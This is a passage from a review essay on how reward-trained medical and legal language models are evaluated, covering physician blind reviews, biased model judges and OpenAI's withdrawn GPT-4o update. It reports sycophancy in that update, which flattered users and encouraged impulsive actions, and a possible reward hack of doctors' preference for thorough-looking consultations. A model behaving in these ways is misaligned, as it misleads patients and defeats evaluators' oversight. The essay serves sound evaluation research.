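| Safety of the management plan | 42.3% | +0.53 |
| Empathy and tone | 29.9% | +0.33 |
| Accuracy (no invented information) | at most 22.7% | +0.07 |

Accuracy improved least, and the change was not statistically significant. The physicians saw no difference in accuracy between the two models in 77.3% of cases, which Liévin and colleagues take to mean that both models rarely invent information. The heavy penalties may have helped prevent a decline like the one Mahmoud and colleagues found with rubrics that seldom penalised errors, though only a run without the penalties could confirm this.

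Tying or winning a comparison does not show that a model is safe, however. A separate test, graded by Gemini 3.1 Pro, used 200 simulated patients who behaved in difficult ways, such as playing down an emergency. The trained model still missed a warning sign in 31.5% of these cases, down from 45.5% before training, and took a contraindicated action in 16.5%, down from 21.5%.

Thoroughness may also have influenced the reviewers' overall verdict, since extra questions are easy to notice in a transcript. On two outside tests with known diagnoses, accuracy rose from 81.4% to 85.6% and from 53.5% to 60.0%, but neither gain was statistically significant. The review is therefore strong evidence that consultations became more thorough, but weaker evidence that diagnoses became more accurate.

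Oncologists who reviewed 100 cancer cases blind also found that the trained model took better histories. But they noticed that it often asked several questions at once, which could overwhelm someone facing a possible cancer diagnosis. The penalty for long consultations may have encouraged this, because combining questions saves turns.

Liévin and colleagues also compared the physicians' verdicts with scores from a model judge that used a separate rubric for each case. Where physicians preferred the trained model, the judge typically scored it 0.61 points higher than the original on a five-point scale. In the 12 cases where they did not, the judge still scored it 0.31 points higher. The researchers suspect that training against a similar judge caused this bias. Another possible explanation is that the physicians sometimes saw an unusually poor run, since they apparently saw only one run of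 each case, while the judge's scores are averages over three.

### A judge that always chose the trained model

In *Multi-Objective Alignment of Language Models for Personalized Psychotherapy*, Beikzadeh, Asadollah salmanpour and colleagues (2026) trained Mistral-7B, a small open model, to answer people seeking mental health support. They surveyed 335 people who had recently had a mental health disorder, then had GPT-5 play 100 of them and rank possible answers. They used the rankings to build preference pairs and reward models for safety and five other qualities, including empathy and respect for the patient's autonomy, and combined all six in a version of DPO.

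Six licensed clinicians then compared the trained and original models' answers to 100 questions. They preferred the trained model's answers overall and on each of the six qualities. GPT-5, now simulating 50 other patients, judged the same answers.

| Agreement where the clinicians had a clear majority | Overall preference | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 with the majority of clinicians | 70.3% | 71.6% |
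| One clinician with the majority of the others | 65.5% | 80.0% |

Beikzadeh and colleagues conclude that their model judge, GPT-5, can stand in for experts. On overall preference, it agreed with the clinicians on 70.3% of the questions where they had a clear majority, but it chose the trained model every time. A program that always answered "trained model" would have scored the same, so Cohen's kappa for GPT-5 is 0. That score reflects how often the clinicians preferred the trained model, not how well GPT-5 can tell good answers from bad ones.

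Judging by the published counts, the clinicians favoured the trained model on 64 questions and the original on 27, with nine ties. A split that uneven would be very unlikely if they had no preference. The improvement was therefore probably real, but GPT-5, which had also supplied the training preferences, made it look almost universal. The clinicians agreed little about individual questions (kappa 0.048). Most of them may have leaned towards the trained model while disagreeing about which questions it answered better.

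On safety, GPT-5 agreed with the majority less often than a single clinician did. This matters because the evidence that training had balanced safety against empathy also came from GPT-5. It judged that a version trained only on empathy won 93.6% of comparisons on empathy and 47.8% on safety, while a version trained on both won 77.6% and 62.6%. The clinicians reviewed neither version.

In a smaller study, *Dual-Agent Co-Training for Health Coaching via Implicit Adversarial Preference Optimization* (2026), one practitioner judged 80 preference pairs from different stages of training and agreed with the model judge on 62 of them. The paper suggests that agreement becomes harder once the coach stops making obvious mistakes, because the judge and the practitioner may weigh the subtler differences that remain differently.

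Clinicians in the two larger studies compared the original model with only one trained version, so their judgements cannot show whether training went on too long. Reviewers who saw only the start and end of Mahmoud and colleagues' weak-verifier run could have judged it a success, even though its HealthBench score had fallen from its peak. Experts would have to rate several versions saved during training to find the peak.

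### Comparisons without the untrained model

Some blind reviews leave out the untrained model. In *Multi-Modal Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Radiology Report Generation*, Baba, Kishikawa and Kodera (2026) trained MARL-Rad to write chest X-ray reports. Three models describe the left, right and centre of the chest, and a fourth combines their descriptions. The reward is the sum of three of the automatic radiology metrics that other researchers have used for training.

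Six physicians compared the system's reports with the radiologists' original reports for ten X-rays. The overall vote was nearly even but slightly favoured the generated reports. Baba and colleagues call the two kinds of report clinically comparable but acknowledge that the evaluation was small.

The comparison was too small to support much of a conclusion. Even if all 60 votes were independent, an even split would be compatible with a true preference for the generated reports of between about 37% and 63%. Votes on the same X-ray are not independent, so the real uncertainty is greater. If one generated report in 20 contained a serious error, there would be a 60% chance that none of the ten reviewed did.

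Even a larger review of the same kind could not show that the training helped, because the untrained model might have done equally well against the radiologists. On GREEN, a metric not used in the reward, the trained system scored 0.398 and the untrained model scored 0.388.

The legal evidence has a similar gap. *Thomson* (2026) describes a much larger blind comparison of a legal AI system with its competitors. The evaluators wrote 3,035 tasks from their daily work, 2,009 of them legal, and chose between anonymous answers. This is a realistic test of which product people prefer, but the products differ in their models, search tools and training, so a preference for one is weak evidence about any particular reward.

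In *ConRub-Med* (2026), two medical experts blindly rated the rubric criteria used in training, but not the trained model's answers. They found the criteria more clinically relevant than those from a simpler method. However, the earlier rubric experiments showed that a policy can satisfy relevant criteria and still give worse answers. *ConRub-Med* also states that its tests do not establish safety for patients.

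### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

The clinical studies used simulated patients, online posts and archived X-rays, so they cannot show what happens when a faulty reward affects a product in use. OpenAI has described such a case, but it involved ChatGPT, a general assistant, not a specialised medical or legal product.

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. The new version was noticeably sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began restoring the previous version three days later.

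OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which sometimes favour agreeable answers. The company believes that this signal and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, combined to weaken the main reward signal that had kept sycophancy in check.

OpenAI's usual tests did not reveal the update's sycophancy, and none of the formal evaluations for release measured it. The update did well on automatic evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI chose the favourable results over the testers' impressions and released the update, a decision it later called wrong.

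The testers were experienced model designers, not doctors or lawyers, and their warning was vague, but it was a better guide than the measurements. OpenAI has since said it will block a release over problems such as sycophancy or unreliability even when user tests look good.

OpenAI's account is good evidence that a company can release a worse model despite favourable results, but it does not establish how much of the damage the ratings caused. OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment, and the account includes no experiment that removes the new reward signal while keeping the other changes.

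A medical or legal product that learned from user ratings would run a similar risk. A patient may give a thumbs-up to an answer that wrongly calls a lump harmless, and a client may do the same for one that overstates the strength of a legal claim. Neither has a reason to change the rating until they learn of the mistake.

### What blind review can miss

Hiding which model experts are reviewing keeps them from favouring one they expect to be better. It does not help them find rare errors, which a sample of 97 consultations will probably not contain. If training doubled the rate of an error from one in 1,000 consultations to two, a study would need roughly 23,500 consultations with each model for an 80% chance of detecting the change at the usual significance level. Testing for a particular error takes fewer cases if they are designed to provoke it, but the designers must know which error to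 look for.

Preference votes can also hide a severe error that does appear. If a model is slightly better in 96 of 97 consultations and recommends a fatal dose in the remaining one, it wins about 99% of the votes. Asking reviewers separately whether each answer could cause serious harm would keep that case visible.

Some harm appears only after the conversation ends. For example, a reassuring reply may comfort someone today but delay treatment for months. Beikzadeh and colleagues did not measure whether people's symptoms improved, and Liévin and colleagues call for studies with real patients. In its first statement about GPT-4o, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

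Experts can also miss faults, especially when checking means looking something up. A physician can compare a clinical note with the transcript and spot an invented symptom, but may accept a plausible claim about an unfamiliar drug. The reward may even favour the same faults that physicians miss. Liévin and colleagues based parts of their reward on scales from earlier clinical evaluations, so if doctors tend to overrate consultations that look thorough, the model could learn to exploit that tendency.

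Marking substance separately from style offers some protection against well-written answers that are wrong. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (2025), a Polish examining committee marked legal judgments written by language models. It praised their style and language but gave every model zero for its use of legal provisions. The paper warns that such texts could give non-experts a "false sense of legal correctness". Experts working quickly or outside their specialty could make the same mistake. Researchers could measure this risk by planting errors in some answers and counting how many the reviewers catch.
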